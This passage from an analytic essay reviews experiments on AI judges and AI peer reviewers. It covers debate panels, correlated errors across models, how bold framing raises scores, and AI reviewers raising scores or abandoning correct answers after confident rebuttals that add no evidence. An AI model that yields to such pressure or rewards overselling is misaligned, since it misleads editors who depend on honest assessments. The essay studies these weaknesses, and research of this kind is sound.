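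It is less clear why accuracy was almost nine points higher with personas. Telling the debaters about the persona made little difference, since accuracy was 77.3% when they did not know it. In consultancy at least, the persona prompts also contained fuller rules about citing and checking evidence than the plain prompts, so the personas may not account for the whole gain.

The human judges were not comparable either. For the COVID-19 debates, the researchers picked 51 people who had already done consultancies, favouring those who engaged thoughtfully and reasoned clearly. These judges assessed about nine debates each, whereas people in the newer experiment assessed one. Selection and practice may help explain why they reached 70% instead of 58%, and may also have exaggerated debate's advantage over consultancy.

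Broadly correct views gave people little protection from a single advocate. The accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs fell from 63% to 56% after consultancy. When a consultant argued against an answer a judge had got right, only 49% of judges kept it. A reviewer who knows a field in general may still lack the specific fact needed to resist a confident author.

### Panels that vote and panels that talk

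An editor can ask several reviewers instead of one. To test whether this helps, Carro and colleagues sorted human judges into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, so that one judge with a confidence of 90 could outvote two with 40 and 30, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure for people in the experiment.

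Both gains were significant, but the tests compare groups before and after a debate, not groups with individual judges. Individual judges averaged about 59% accuracy after a debate, so weighted voting may have added about six points, though these tests do not confirm that advantage. Groups of people who discussed a debate after reading it became no more accurate (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

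No panel method made AI judges significantly more accurate at the end than at the start. The researchers built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned the false belief to just under or just over half of each panel. Voting in panels of three raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, a gain that could be due to chance, and seven judges did not do significantly better than three. Requiring the judges to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

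The experiment's design largely determines the voting result. Three-judge panels with mostly true beliefs were right 95% of the time after the debate, and panels with mostly false beliefs were right 12% of the time, for an average of about 54%. The experiment therefore shows what happens when most copies share a mistake, but it can't show how often copies of a real reviewer would share one.

When uniform panels deliberated without having to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers much more often than judges in the majority. Correct minorities also changed their answers more often than incorrect ones (25.8% versus 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% versus 8.6% in panels of seven). This difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so it only weakly suggests that false positions are more persuasive. There is much stronger evidence of pressure to conform to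 the majority.

The pattern reversed in mixed panels, which combined five models and various demographic personas. In panels of seven, 27.8% of incorrect minorities switched, compared with 11.1% of correct ones. Deliberation raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, a significant gain, although half of it only recovered accuracy lost during the debate. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so it is impossible to tell which helped.

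Weighting AI votes by confidence is also risky. AI judges assigned a false belief were usually more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, but among people, the most confident answers after a debate were more often correct.

### Averaging several copies of one reviewer

How much an extra reviewer adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as

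*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With *r* = 0, nine judges count as nine. With *r* = 1, they count as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten other judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

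Copies of a single model should do worse than this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. Choosing the best reviewers may therefore not produce independent ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested smaller models as judges, the best three-judge jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. Seven copies whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 would be worth about 1.2 independent reviewers.

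Scores have the same problem. Suppose that a paper deserves a 5, but the word "solves" adds 1.5 points to the score from every copy of the judge. Averaging seven scores removes most of each copy's random error but none of the shared inflation, so the result is about 6.5. The editor may then trust the inflated score more because the copies agree.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found signs that AI reviewers of machine-learning papers share preferences. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. In reviews submitted to a real conference, average human scores also predicted acceptance better than average AI scores. This comparison favours human reviewers, because most of the conference's reviews were not AI-generated and so had more influence on its decisions.

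*ReviewerToo* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It found that combining reviews from AI reviewers with different personas, such as permissive or critical, consistently worked better than using a single review. Combining a lenient reviewer with a harsh one can correct for both biases, but it would not help if the same overstatement impressed both reviewers equally.

These results suggest using different models instead of copies of one model, and collecting their scores before any of them sees another's review. An editor with only one model might learn more by asking a second copy whether the paper's results support the word "solves" than by asking it for another overall score.

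## AI reviewers reading the same paper with stronger and weaker framing

The 1.5 points that the word "solves" added in the averaging example is an invented figure. Measuring the real effect of such wording requires giving AI reviewers several versions of one paper that describe the same results more boldly or more cautiously. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 120 papers. On a ten-point scale, the bolder versions scored up to 0.6 points higher on average than the cautious ones, depending on which feature of the writing had changed. Because papers have no answer key, these results show how much framing changes an AI reviewer's score but can't show how often it leads the reviewer to a wrong judgment.

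### Scores for unaltered papers

Framing has less room to raise a score that is already high, so its effect depends partly on how AI reviewers score unaltered papers. Most comparisons measure AI scores against the average human score at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. That average is a rough benchmark. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, calculate that differences between papers explain only about a third of the variation in individual human scores at ICLR 2025. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and from chance.

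*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) had nine open-weight models from 2025, which anyone can download, score the full text of papers with public reviews. The models' average scores ranged from about 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, typically three to five points above the human scores. The models differed from the human scores by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had rated 3 or lower, but by only 0.6 to 1.0 on papers rated 7 or higher.

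A reviewer that gave every paper 7.5 would be wrong by 5.5 points on a paper that people rated 2, but by only half a point on one they rated 8. These models' smaller errors on good papers are therefore not enough to show that they judge good papers well.

Some models give weak and strong papers nearly the same score. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two open-weight models the text of 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8, while the models' averages were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. When Alharbi added the papers' figures, one model's scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points, but both models became worse at finding errors that Alharbi had inserted. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also reports higher scores from models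 than from people, with averages of 4.3 from people, 6.8 from a GPT model and 7.9 from Llama and Qwen models. The models' scores also varied much less from paper to paper than the human scores did.

Some newer models are no more lenient than human reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. The median score for rejected papers was 4 from human reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Claude, but 6 from Gemini. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones. Human reviewers rated the few papers chosen for talks above other accepted papers, but none of the models distinguished the two groups.

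*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Most models were too generous, especially to weaker submissions, but GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point below the human average.

An AI reviewer that scores too generously may still rank papers sensibly. Huang and Zhou asked GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, to score 232 submissions from their abstracts. Its scores were 2.1 points too high on average, and with a pass mark of 6 it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that people had scored below 6. But its ranking correlated moderately with the human ranking (0.42). Huang and Zhou then took all 11,513 scored submissions and raised the pass mark until the model rejected the same share as the human reviewers had. Its agreement with human decisions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.004 to 0.11,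 which is still poor compared with the 0.34 that a single human reviewer reached.

An editor can therefore correct for some of a reviewer's leniency by raising the pass mark. This would not work for framing, because a higher pass mark would also make it harder for papers without bold wording to pass.

### Six features, each shifted in two directions

Li, Wang and colleagues chose 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human scores, so that very weak and very strong papers were both well represented. They removed anything that identified the authors, then had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write altered versions of each complete paper. Each version changed one of six features:

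- how boldly the authors claim novelty
- how widely they say their findings apply
- how much they emphasise the comparisons in their results
- how prominently they set out their contributions
- how formal the technical language is
- how complex the vocabulary and sentences are

Both models strengthened and weakened each of the six features separately, which made 2,880 versions. Another 1,200 versions strengthened all six together, bringing the total to 4,200 manuscripts, including the originals. Five AI reviewers read the manuscripts under normal and strict instructions, without knowing which version they had, and produced 42,396 usable reviews.

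The weaker versions serve as a control. Suppose the researchers had made only bolder versions and the scores had risen by 0.2 points. Boldness could be the reason, but the rewriting model might also have tidied up clumsy sentences, or the AI reviewers might simply like text written by an AI. A cautious version written by the same model from the same original should have these side effects too. Let *w* be the effect of being rewritten at all and *d* the effect of the direction. Then

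change for the stronger version = *w* + *d*

change for the weaker version = *w* − *d*

The average of the two changes is *w*, and half the difference between them is *d*. For technical language, the more formal versions gained 0.14 points and the plainer ones gained 0.03. That gives *w* = 0.09 and *d* = 0.05, so most of the gain came from rewriting rather than formality. For emphasis on evidence, the changes were +0.29 and −0.30, so *w* is almost zero and *d* is about 0.30.

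The two equations hold only if boldness helps exactly as much as caution hurts. Otherwise, the average no longer cleanly measures the effect of rewriting. Comparing the two versions with each other is still fair, because the same model wrote both from the same text.

### What moved the scores

Averaged over all reviewers, both rewriting models and both sets of instructions, the changes from the original score were as follows.

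| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The reviewers responded to what the authors said about the strength, newness and reach of their work, which are the things an author would oversell. More sophisticated vocabulary made essentially no difference, so the reviewers were not just rewarding impressive prose.

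For novelty and scope, cautious framing lowered scores about twice as much as bold framing raised them. This is probably because conference authors already describe their work boldly, so a rewriting model has more room to weaken the framing than to strengthen it. A careful author who changes "solves" to "improves accuracy on both datasets we tried" may therefore lose more than a bolder competitor would gain by making even stronger claims.

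Nearly every original received a 3, 5, 6 or 8, so an average change of 0.3 means that some papers moved by a point or more while others stayed where they were. Li and colleagues counted any score of 6 or higher as a weak accept. Versions that emphasised the evidence reached that mark 13 percentage points more often than versions that played it down. The gap was 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope. These figures compare the stronger version with the weaker one, so an author who makes an ordinary draft bolder should expect a smaller gain.

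The same three features mattered most for papers of every quality, and they affected the scores of papers that people had rated highly at least as much as those of the rest. For each feature, the stronger version scored higher than the weaker one on more than 100 of the 120 papers, so a few unusual manuscripts cannot account for the result.

AI reviewers' scores did not keep rising as the rhetoric got stronger, however. The six separate gains in the table total almost a full point, but the versions that strengthened all six features in a single pass gained only 0.20 on average. That gain also depended heavily on which model did the rewriting, averaging 0.38 for one and 0.03 for the other.

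Others have found that rewriting a paper can raise its scores without new results. Baumann and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, used an automated, mostly stylistic rewrite to raise AI scores on 60 papers. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that revising only the presentation raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10.

### How the reviewers differed

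Bolder claims raised the scores from some of the five AI reviewers but not others. The next table covers novelty claims under normal instructions, averaged over the two rewriting models. Human reviewers had given the same 120 papers an average score of 4.78.

| Reviewer | Original score | Bolder novelty claims | More cautious claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.72 | +0.11 | −0.37 |
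| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.88 | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.29 | +0.33 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.38 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.20 | −0.11 | −0.48 |

Claude Sonnet 5 marked down both the bolder and the more cautious rewrites, but it scored the bold versions 0.37 points above the cautious ones. It therefore favoured bolder framing, as the other reviewers did, but also seemed to mark down rewritten papers in general. Testing only the bolder versions might have suggested that it penalises bold claims. Across all six features, its average change was −0.22 under normal instructions, while Qwen's was +0.11.

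GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the five, with a gap of only 0.16 points. Authors submitted their papers to ICLR 2026 by September 2025, but GPT-5.5's training data run to December 2025 and Sonnet 5's to January 2026. The training data of both models may therefore have included some of the papers, or discussion of them. This might help explain why GPT-5.5 was so steady and why the two models' scores were closest to the human average. But prior exposure can't fully explain GPT-5.5's steadiness, because Sonnet 5 had a similar advantage and its scores moved more.

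The reviewers ranked the papers in a fairly similar order, with correlations of roughly 0.7 between pairs of models, but they hardly agreed on which papers gained most from being rewritten. Some of this disagreement is noise, since most versions got only one review from each model under each set of instructions. Averaging scores from several models would not remove the preference for bold claims, because all five models share it.

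### Strict instructions

The strict instructions told the reviewer to require concrete evidence before giving a high score and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. If AI reviewers could ignore framing when asked, these instructions should have kept it from affecting their scores.

It did make the AI reviewers harsher. The average score for the single-feature versions fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers scored lower. The share of originals that reached a weak accept fell from 74% to about 32%. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 now scored the original papers slightly below the human average, Qwen almost matched it, and Gemini was still 1.7 points above it. The order of the papers changed little, so strictness had much the same effect as raising the pass mark.

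Strict instructions did not make the reviewers less sensitive to framing. Li and colleagues report that rewriting changed scores by an average of +0.003 points under normal instructions and +0.020 under strict ones. But these averages combine the stronger and weaker versions, whose effects cancel, so they would be close to zero even for a reviewer that responded strongly to framing. The gap between the two versions' scores is a better measure. Averaged over the six features, it rose from 0.27 points under normal instructions to 0.34 under strict ones, and for emphasis on evidence it rose from 0.46 to 0.72. Qwen's average gap became smaller, so it is fair to say that strictness had no consistent effect across individual reviewers, but on average it slightly increased their sensitivity to framing.

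Gemini's scores suggest that it seemed fairly robust to framing because it gave nearly every paper the same score. Under normal instructions, it gave 104 of the 120 originals an 8 and seldom went higher, so bolder wording could hardly raise its scores. Among the versions GPT-5.5 wrote, those with strong emphasis on evidence averaged 7.77 and those with weak emphasis averaged 7.47. Under strict instructions, the same versions averaged 7.08 and 5.97, which widened the gap from 0.30 points to 1.11. Before concluding that an AI reviewer resists framing, an editor should check that its scores distinguish between papers.

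Telling AI reviewers to check a paper's claims against its results may do more than a general demand for rigour, because it gives them a reason to lower the scores of oversold papers in particular rather than of every paper. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted a table. Some of the errors oversold the results, such as changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". The two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check the claims against the results. Alharbi did not test whether the instruction made their scores less sensitive to framing.

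### Changed claims, clearer writing and chance

Some of the altered versions may have differed in content as well as tone. Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to keep the methods, reported values, comparisons and findings, but their software checked only items such as citations, equations, code and image files. The models could reword captions, reorganise tables and reinterpret results, and the instructions did not require every sentence to keep its meaning.

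How much a score change matters depends on its direction. If a bolder version claimed more than the results support, a careful reviewer should have marked it down. A higher score would mean the reviewer rewarded overselling, which is a more serious failure than reacting to tone. If a more cautious version dropped a comparison that readers need, a lower score would be reasonable. The effects of novelty and scope came mostly from losses under cautious wording, so some of those losses may be justified. Finding out how many would require comparing the claims in both versions with the results, paper by paper.

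Reviewers may also be right to reward clearer writing. Emphasis on evidence is the easiest of the three main features to defend, because pointing readers to a real comparison helps them check it, while a bolder claim of novelty gives them nothing extra to check. Reviewers also scored each paper's presentation, soundness and contribution, which allows a partial test of whether clarity drove the changes in overall score. If it had, those changes should have followed changes in presentation scores, but the correlations were weak, between −0.06 and 0.30 across the combinations of reviewer, rewriting model and instructions. For most reviewers, changes in the overall score were more closely correlated with changes in contribution or soundness, with correlations as high as 0.80 for contribution and 0.63 for soundness.

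This suggests that framing changed how the reviewers judged the science. It isn't conclusive, because a model that has already reached a higher overall score may raise its other ratings to match. Still, Li, Xiong and colleagues found that nearly all of their AI reviewers criticised unclear writing less often than people did, which also makes clearer writing an unlikely explanation.

Chance explains another result better than the idea that rhetoric rescues weak papers. Papers that an AI reviewer had originally scored low tended to score higher after rewriting, and papers it had scored high tended to score lower. When the researchers strengthened the emphasis on evidence, papers that began at 3 or lower gained 1.05 points on average under normal instructions, while those that began at 8 or higher lost 0.19.

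But an AI reviewer's scores for the same paper vary, and a very low score is often partly due to chance. A second score will tend to be higher even if nobody has changed a word, an effect called regression to the mean. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini score the same abstracts three times, and differences between papers explained only about 42% of the variation. With scores that noisy, a paper that first scored two points below average should score only about 0.8 points below it the next time, an apparent gain of 1.2 points. Newer models reading full papers may score more consistently, but the effect will not disappear.

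Stronger rhetoric can't be the only reason that scores rose, because some papers also gained when they were rewritten with weaker framing. GPT-5.5, as a reviewer, gave 12 of the originals a 3 under normal instructions. Those papers gained 0.67 points when the rewriting models emphasised the evidence, and 0.50 or 0.67, depending on the rewriting model, when they played it down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean and the limits of the scale may explain part of this pattern.

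Regression to the mean doesn't threaten the main result. The researchers chose papers by their human scores, so the full set of 120 should contain about as many lucky AI scores as unlucky ones. The gap between stronger and weaker versions is safer still, because it doesn't depend on the original score:

(stronger − original) − (weaker − original) = stronger − weaker.

The changes from the original are a little less reliable, because each reviewer scored each original only once, and that score is the baseline for all 24 of the paper's single-feature versions. If Sonnet 5 happened to score the originals too high, it would appear to mark down every rewritten version. Across 120 papers this chance error should be small, but it could explain part of Sonnet 5's apparent tendency to score rewritten papers lower.

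Li and colleagues did not give the altered versions to human reviewers, who might also score a modestly framed paper lower, perhaps by more than 0.35 points. The experiment therefore shows that AI reviewers respond to framing, but not that they respond to it more than human reviewers do.

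## AI reviewers faced with cautious wording and rebuttals that add no evidence

Authors can influence an AI reviewer through the wording of their paper and through their reply to the review. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same 100 papers. Cautious wording lowered the scores, and confident replies that added no evidence raised them. The replies had a larger effect, but it is harder to interpret because the experiment doesn't show how a good reply, or a simple request to reconsider, would have affected the scores.

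Wang and colleagues drew 25 ICLR 2025 submissions at random from each of four groups: rejected papers, papers accepted as posters, and two higher tiers called spotlights and orals. They removed anything that identified the authors and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score each paper from 0 to 10. Three-quarters of the sample were accepted papers, compared with about a third of all submissions that year, but they found similar effects at every level of quality.

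### Cautious, neutral and bold versions

In the wording test, a program rephrased each paper's key claims in a cautious, a neutral and a bold tone. The average changes from the original score were as follows.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The neutral version is a check on whether rewriting alone changes scores. Its scores were indistinguishable from the originals', so neither model seems to mark papers down merely because a program has reworded them.

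Wang and colleagues say the bold versions scored nearly the same as the originals, and conclude that AI reviewers specifically penalize uncertainty. That fits Gemini, which deducted five times as much for caution as for boldness, but not GPT 5.1, which deducted almost the same amount for both. GPT 5.1 may have marked down the bold versions because some of their claims went further than the results, as a good reviewer should.

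Gemini would therefore favor a bold author over a careful one with the same results, since it scored the bold version 0.42 points higher than the cautious one. GPT 5.1 scored the bold version only 0.02 points higher. Li and colleagues also found a penalty for caution, but their bolder versions gained points on average. They told their rewriting models to strengthen only claims that the paper supported. Wang and colleagues describe no such limit, so their bold versions may have oversold the research more.

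### Why a penalty for caution still favours overselling

If an AI reviewer rewards boldness, authors have a reason to keep exaggerating, because each stronger claim might be rewarded a little more. If it penalizes caution instead, they only have a reason to delete qualifications, and they have nothing more to gain after shortening "improves accuracy on both datasets we tried" to "improves accuracy".

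Gemini and GPT 5.1 both still give the less careful author an advantage, because papers compete with one another. Suppose that three papers have equally good results, and that each would score 6.0 in ordinary wording. With Gemini's average changes, cautious wording lowers the score to about 5.5 and bold wording to about 5.9, so the bold paper still finishes well ahead of the cautious one. With GPT 5.1, cautious and bold wording both lower the score to about 5.75, so ordinary wording is the best choice. If most authors already describe their work rather confidently, choosing ordinary wording still means dropping some honest qualifications.

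A reviewer could have a reason to mark down cautious papers, because authors who know of a weakness in their results probably hedge more. In this experiment, however, a program had added the hedges, so they gave no new information about the results. The reviewers could not know this, but they could have checked the claims against the results in the paper.

An earlier experiment suggests that some AI judges penalise hedging even when they are given the correct answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), judges saw a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and had to say whether the other model's answer was correct. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am confident" without changing the facts. Llama 3 8B, a small model, accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form, 90% with confident phrases and only 48% with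 uncertain ones. The much larger Llama 3 70B accepted 95%, 94% and 92%. Human judges based their decisions on whether the answer was correct.

Plain wording came first, confident wording slightly behind and uncertain wording last, the same order as Gemini's in the newer experiment. The penalty for uncertain wording was much smaller for the larger Llama model, but a paper's reviewer has no reference answer to check it against.

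### Confident replies without new evidence

The second test began with the AI reviewer's criticisms of a paper. A program wrote a confident reply that contradicted them but offered no new evidence, and the reviewer then scored the paper again. Scores rose by an average of 0.42 points with Gemini and 0.65 with GPT 5.1, and none fell.

The reviewers raised most scores by a small amount. The share that rose is 81% according to the paper's main text and 89% according to the caption of the accompanying figure, but the discrepancy makes little difference to the size of the effect. If no score fell, the overall average increase of 0.53 points means that the raised scores went up by an average of about 0.65 points assuming the 81% share, or 0.60 assuming 89%.

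Suppose a reviewer objects to the word "solves" because the author tested only two datasets. The author replies that the reviewer has misunderstood the field and that any expert would recognise these two datasets as decisive. The reply adds no evidence, but the paper's score rises by half a point. If every author did this, the ranking would stay roughly the same, but an author who accepts a fair criticism or doesn't reply would fall behind those who argue this way.

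### What a better control would show

A rebuttal with no new evidence can still justify a higher score, for example by pointing to a table the reviewer overlooked. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the original criticisms were sound, so some of the score increases may have been justified. Probably not all of them were, since scores rose about as much for rejected papers as for the best ones.

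The result would be much easier to interpret with two more conditions, one in which the reviewer gets only a request to reconsider and one in which it gets a sound rebuttal. Let *q* be the average rise after the bare request, *c* the rise after the confident reply and *s* the rise after the sound rebuttal. Then *c* − *q* is the effect of the confident contradiction, and *s* − *c* is the extra effect of a good answer.

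If *q* were also about half a point, AI reviewers would be raising their scores just because they were asked twice, and the author's confidence would have added nothing. If *q* were zero, the reply itself would have caused the increase. If a sound rebuttal gained two points, the reviewer could tell good replies from empty ones, even if it was a little too generous to the empty ones. If a sound rebuttal also gained only half a point, the second score would be useless to an editor.

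In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) used a control much like the bare request. They challenged eleven models' answers to moral and arithmetic questions, then repeated each conversation with the challenge deleted, so the model only had to answer again. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed roughly a quarter of its answers without being challenged. A test without this control would have counted those changes as giving in.

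Models also changed their answers for different reasons. Without a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculations in 15% of arithmetic replies. Under four of the six polite challenges, it did so in 70% to 91%, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without showing any calculation. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers to the moral questions.

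An editor who sees only that a score has risen cannot tell whether the reviewer behaved like Sonnet or Haiku. The text of the second review might help, because a reviewer that has rechecked the paper should be able to name the result that changed its assessment.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that small open-weight models adopted a user's answer 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often when the user's objection named that answer than when it only expressed doubt. A rebuttal that asks for a score of 8 might therefore work better than one that only disputes the criticisms. The gains of 0.42 and 0.65 were measured with one style of reply, and other styles could produce larger or smaller gains.

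### Reasoned replies without new results

*ReviewerToo* comes closer to testing sound rebuttals. It had an AI agent play the author and answer the reviews of ICLR 2025 papers. The agent had to cite the reviewers' claims or the literature in its replies. It could promise changes, such as further experiments, but had no new results to offer. Three AI reviewers with different priorities then reconsidered their decisions.

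The table compares those decisions with the conference's own.

| Reviewer's priority | Accepted papers that it accepted, before → after | Rejected papers that it accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 76.0% → 88.0% | 31.6% → 55.5% |
| Clear explanation | 48.7% → 76.3% | 11.2% → 50.2% |
| Experiments | 45.4% → 73.5% | 12.9% → 51.5% |

These figures are based on reading the paper's numbers as rates of correct decisions. The paper labels them as false positive and false negative rates, which appears to be a mistake, because a reviewer with such high error rates could not be about 70% accurate. Reading them as rates of correct decisions also makes them agree with the paper's other results.

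The replies made all three reviewers more willing to accept both the papers that the conference accepted and those it rejected. In the formula for judge accuracy, *a* rose by 12 to 28 percentage points, but *b* rose by 24 to 39, so the reviewers became worse at telling the two groups apart. *ReviewerToo* names deference to authors as a possible reason.

This experiment also didn't test a bare request to reconsider, and the conference's decisions are an imperfect standard of correctness. The result is still discouraging, because these replies at least had to engage with the criticisms. An agent that had to defend every paper could apparently produce plausible answers even for the weak ones.

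### The same counterargument, as a reply and side by side

AI reviewers might judge rebuttals better if they did not have to respond to the author directly. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared how models judged the same arguments with and without having to respond directly. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions from five datasets and explain their reasoning. For each model, they collected questions on which another model had given a different answer. The model's own answer was right in about half of these cases, and the other answer was right in the rest.

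In the first condition, the model saw the other answer and its full reasoning as a follow-up message in the same conversation. In the second, it saw both answers together in a new conversation and was asked to pick the more accurate one. On average, the models chose the other answer 56.1% of the time as a follow-up and 43.6% of the time side by side. Seven of the eight models chose it more often as a follow-up, although for two of them the difference could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, at 86.0% as a follow-up and 56.5% side by side. GPT-4o mini chose the other answer less often as a follow-up (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%).

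Kim and Khashabi also tried short challenges with no reasoning. The next table gives averages for the eight models. The accuracy column is calculated on the assumption that half of the original answers were right and the model always ended with one of the two answers.

| How the model met the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31% | 56% | 62% |
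| Reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 61% |
| "Are you sure?", with the other answer | 43% | 65% | 61% |
| "The answer should be" the other one | 76% | 93% | 59% |
| Formal request to assess the other answer | 16% | 32% | 58% |

The wording of the challenge strongly affected how often the models gave in but barely affected how often they ended up right. A blunt assertion with no reasons won 84.5% of the time overall, well ahead of a full argument. The models may have taken "The answer should be C" as an instruction to give that answer rather than being persuaded by it. With the formal wording, the same bare answer won only 24.1% of the time.

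Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting a disagreement as an evaluation in a new conversation. For a paper, an editor could give a fresh copy of the reviewer the criticism, the author's reply and the relevant results, and ask which position the results support. By these figures, that should reduce unwarranted concessions but improve accuracy by only a point or two, because the reviewer would also reject more good replies. The fresh copy would also have no earlier verdict to revise, which may help. In the debates where later rebuttals had little effect, the judge likewise read an exchange between two other models.

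Newer models can also abandon correct answers when no user is pressing them. In *Who Flips?*, after a model answered a question correctly, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed it an argument for a wrong answer, introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers, and the other six models between 17.5% and 97.3%. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to mislead.

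Longer arguments did not consistently work better, whereas fuller reasoning won more often with every model in Kim and Khashabi's experiment. GPT-5.1 gave up 25.1% of its correct answers after a one-sentence argument and 21.3% after ten sentences, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling it that it had written the arguments raised the average share of correct answers it gave up from 23.4% to 30.4%. Since all the arguments were for wrong answers, the experiment cannot show whether GPT-5.1 would accept good corrections as often.

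### Human reviewers after a rebuttal

Human reviewers also raise their scores after rebuttals, by a similar amount on average. For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) saved the scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025 before the conference's website overwrote them. In 2025, the average score rose by 0.37 points, from 4.78 to 5.15, compared with Gemini's gain of 0.42 after the empty replies.

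The averages hide a large difference in behaviour, because a typical human reviewer did not change their score, while a typical AI reviewer in the experiment raised it a little. Three-quarters of the human scores stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell. Even where authors answered the review, only about 30% of scores rose. The increases averaged 1.7 points, partly because the ICLR scale has gaps and a reviewer cannot move from 6 to 7.

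This comparison is still unfair to the AI reviewers. Real authors can run new experiments, correct mistakes and revise the paper during the rebuttal period, so some of the score increases from human reviewers were presumably deserved. Human reviewers can also ignore a reply. In 2025, they joined the discussion for only about half of the reviews, whereas the AI reviewers had to give a new score every time.

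Kargaran and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the authors' replies and looked for associations with changes in reviewers' scores. Clarifications backed by evidence tended to go with increases, and vague defences with unchanged scores. But bare agreement or disagreement also went with increases, and all of these estimates varied a good deal from run to run, so the results don't show that human reviewers respond to evidence.

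Kargaran and colleagues warn that the correlations they found do not establish causation. Researchers with stronger papers have more evidence to offer in a reply, and their scores might have risen anyway. Researchers may also write vaguely when a criticism is correct and they cannot answer it. In either case, the paper's quality could explain the correlation even if the reply persuaded no one.

A reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores predicted changes to that score better than anything the author wrote. Low scores tended to rise, especially when the other reviewers had scored the paper higher, and disagreement between reviewers fell by about 9% in 2025. Many of the increases came within an hour after the conference released the reviews, which left authors little time to write a reply.

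## How far results about debates apply to reviewing research

Only the debate experiments had reliable answer keys, and they didn't use research papers. Any estimate of how well an AI reviewer resists overselling therefore has to combine their results with those of the experiments on framing and rebuttals, which did use papers. The table compares the main experiments with ordinary peer review.

| Case | What the judge sees | Who opposes the advocate | What counts as truth | Pressure to persuade |
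|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 reading experiments | Arguments, with verified quotations from a hidden story | A debater with the other answer, or nobody | An answer key | Instructions, plus selection of the most convincing drafts |
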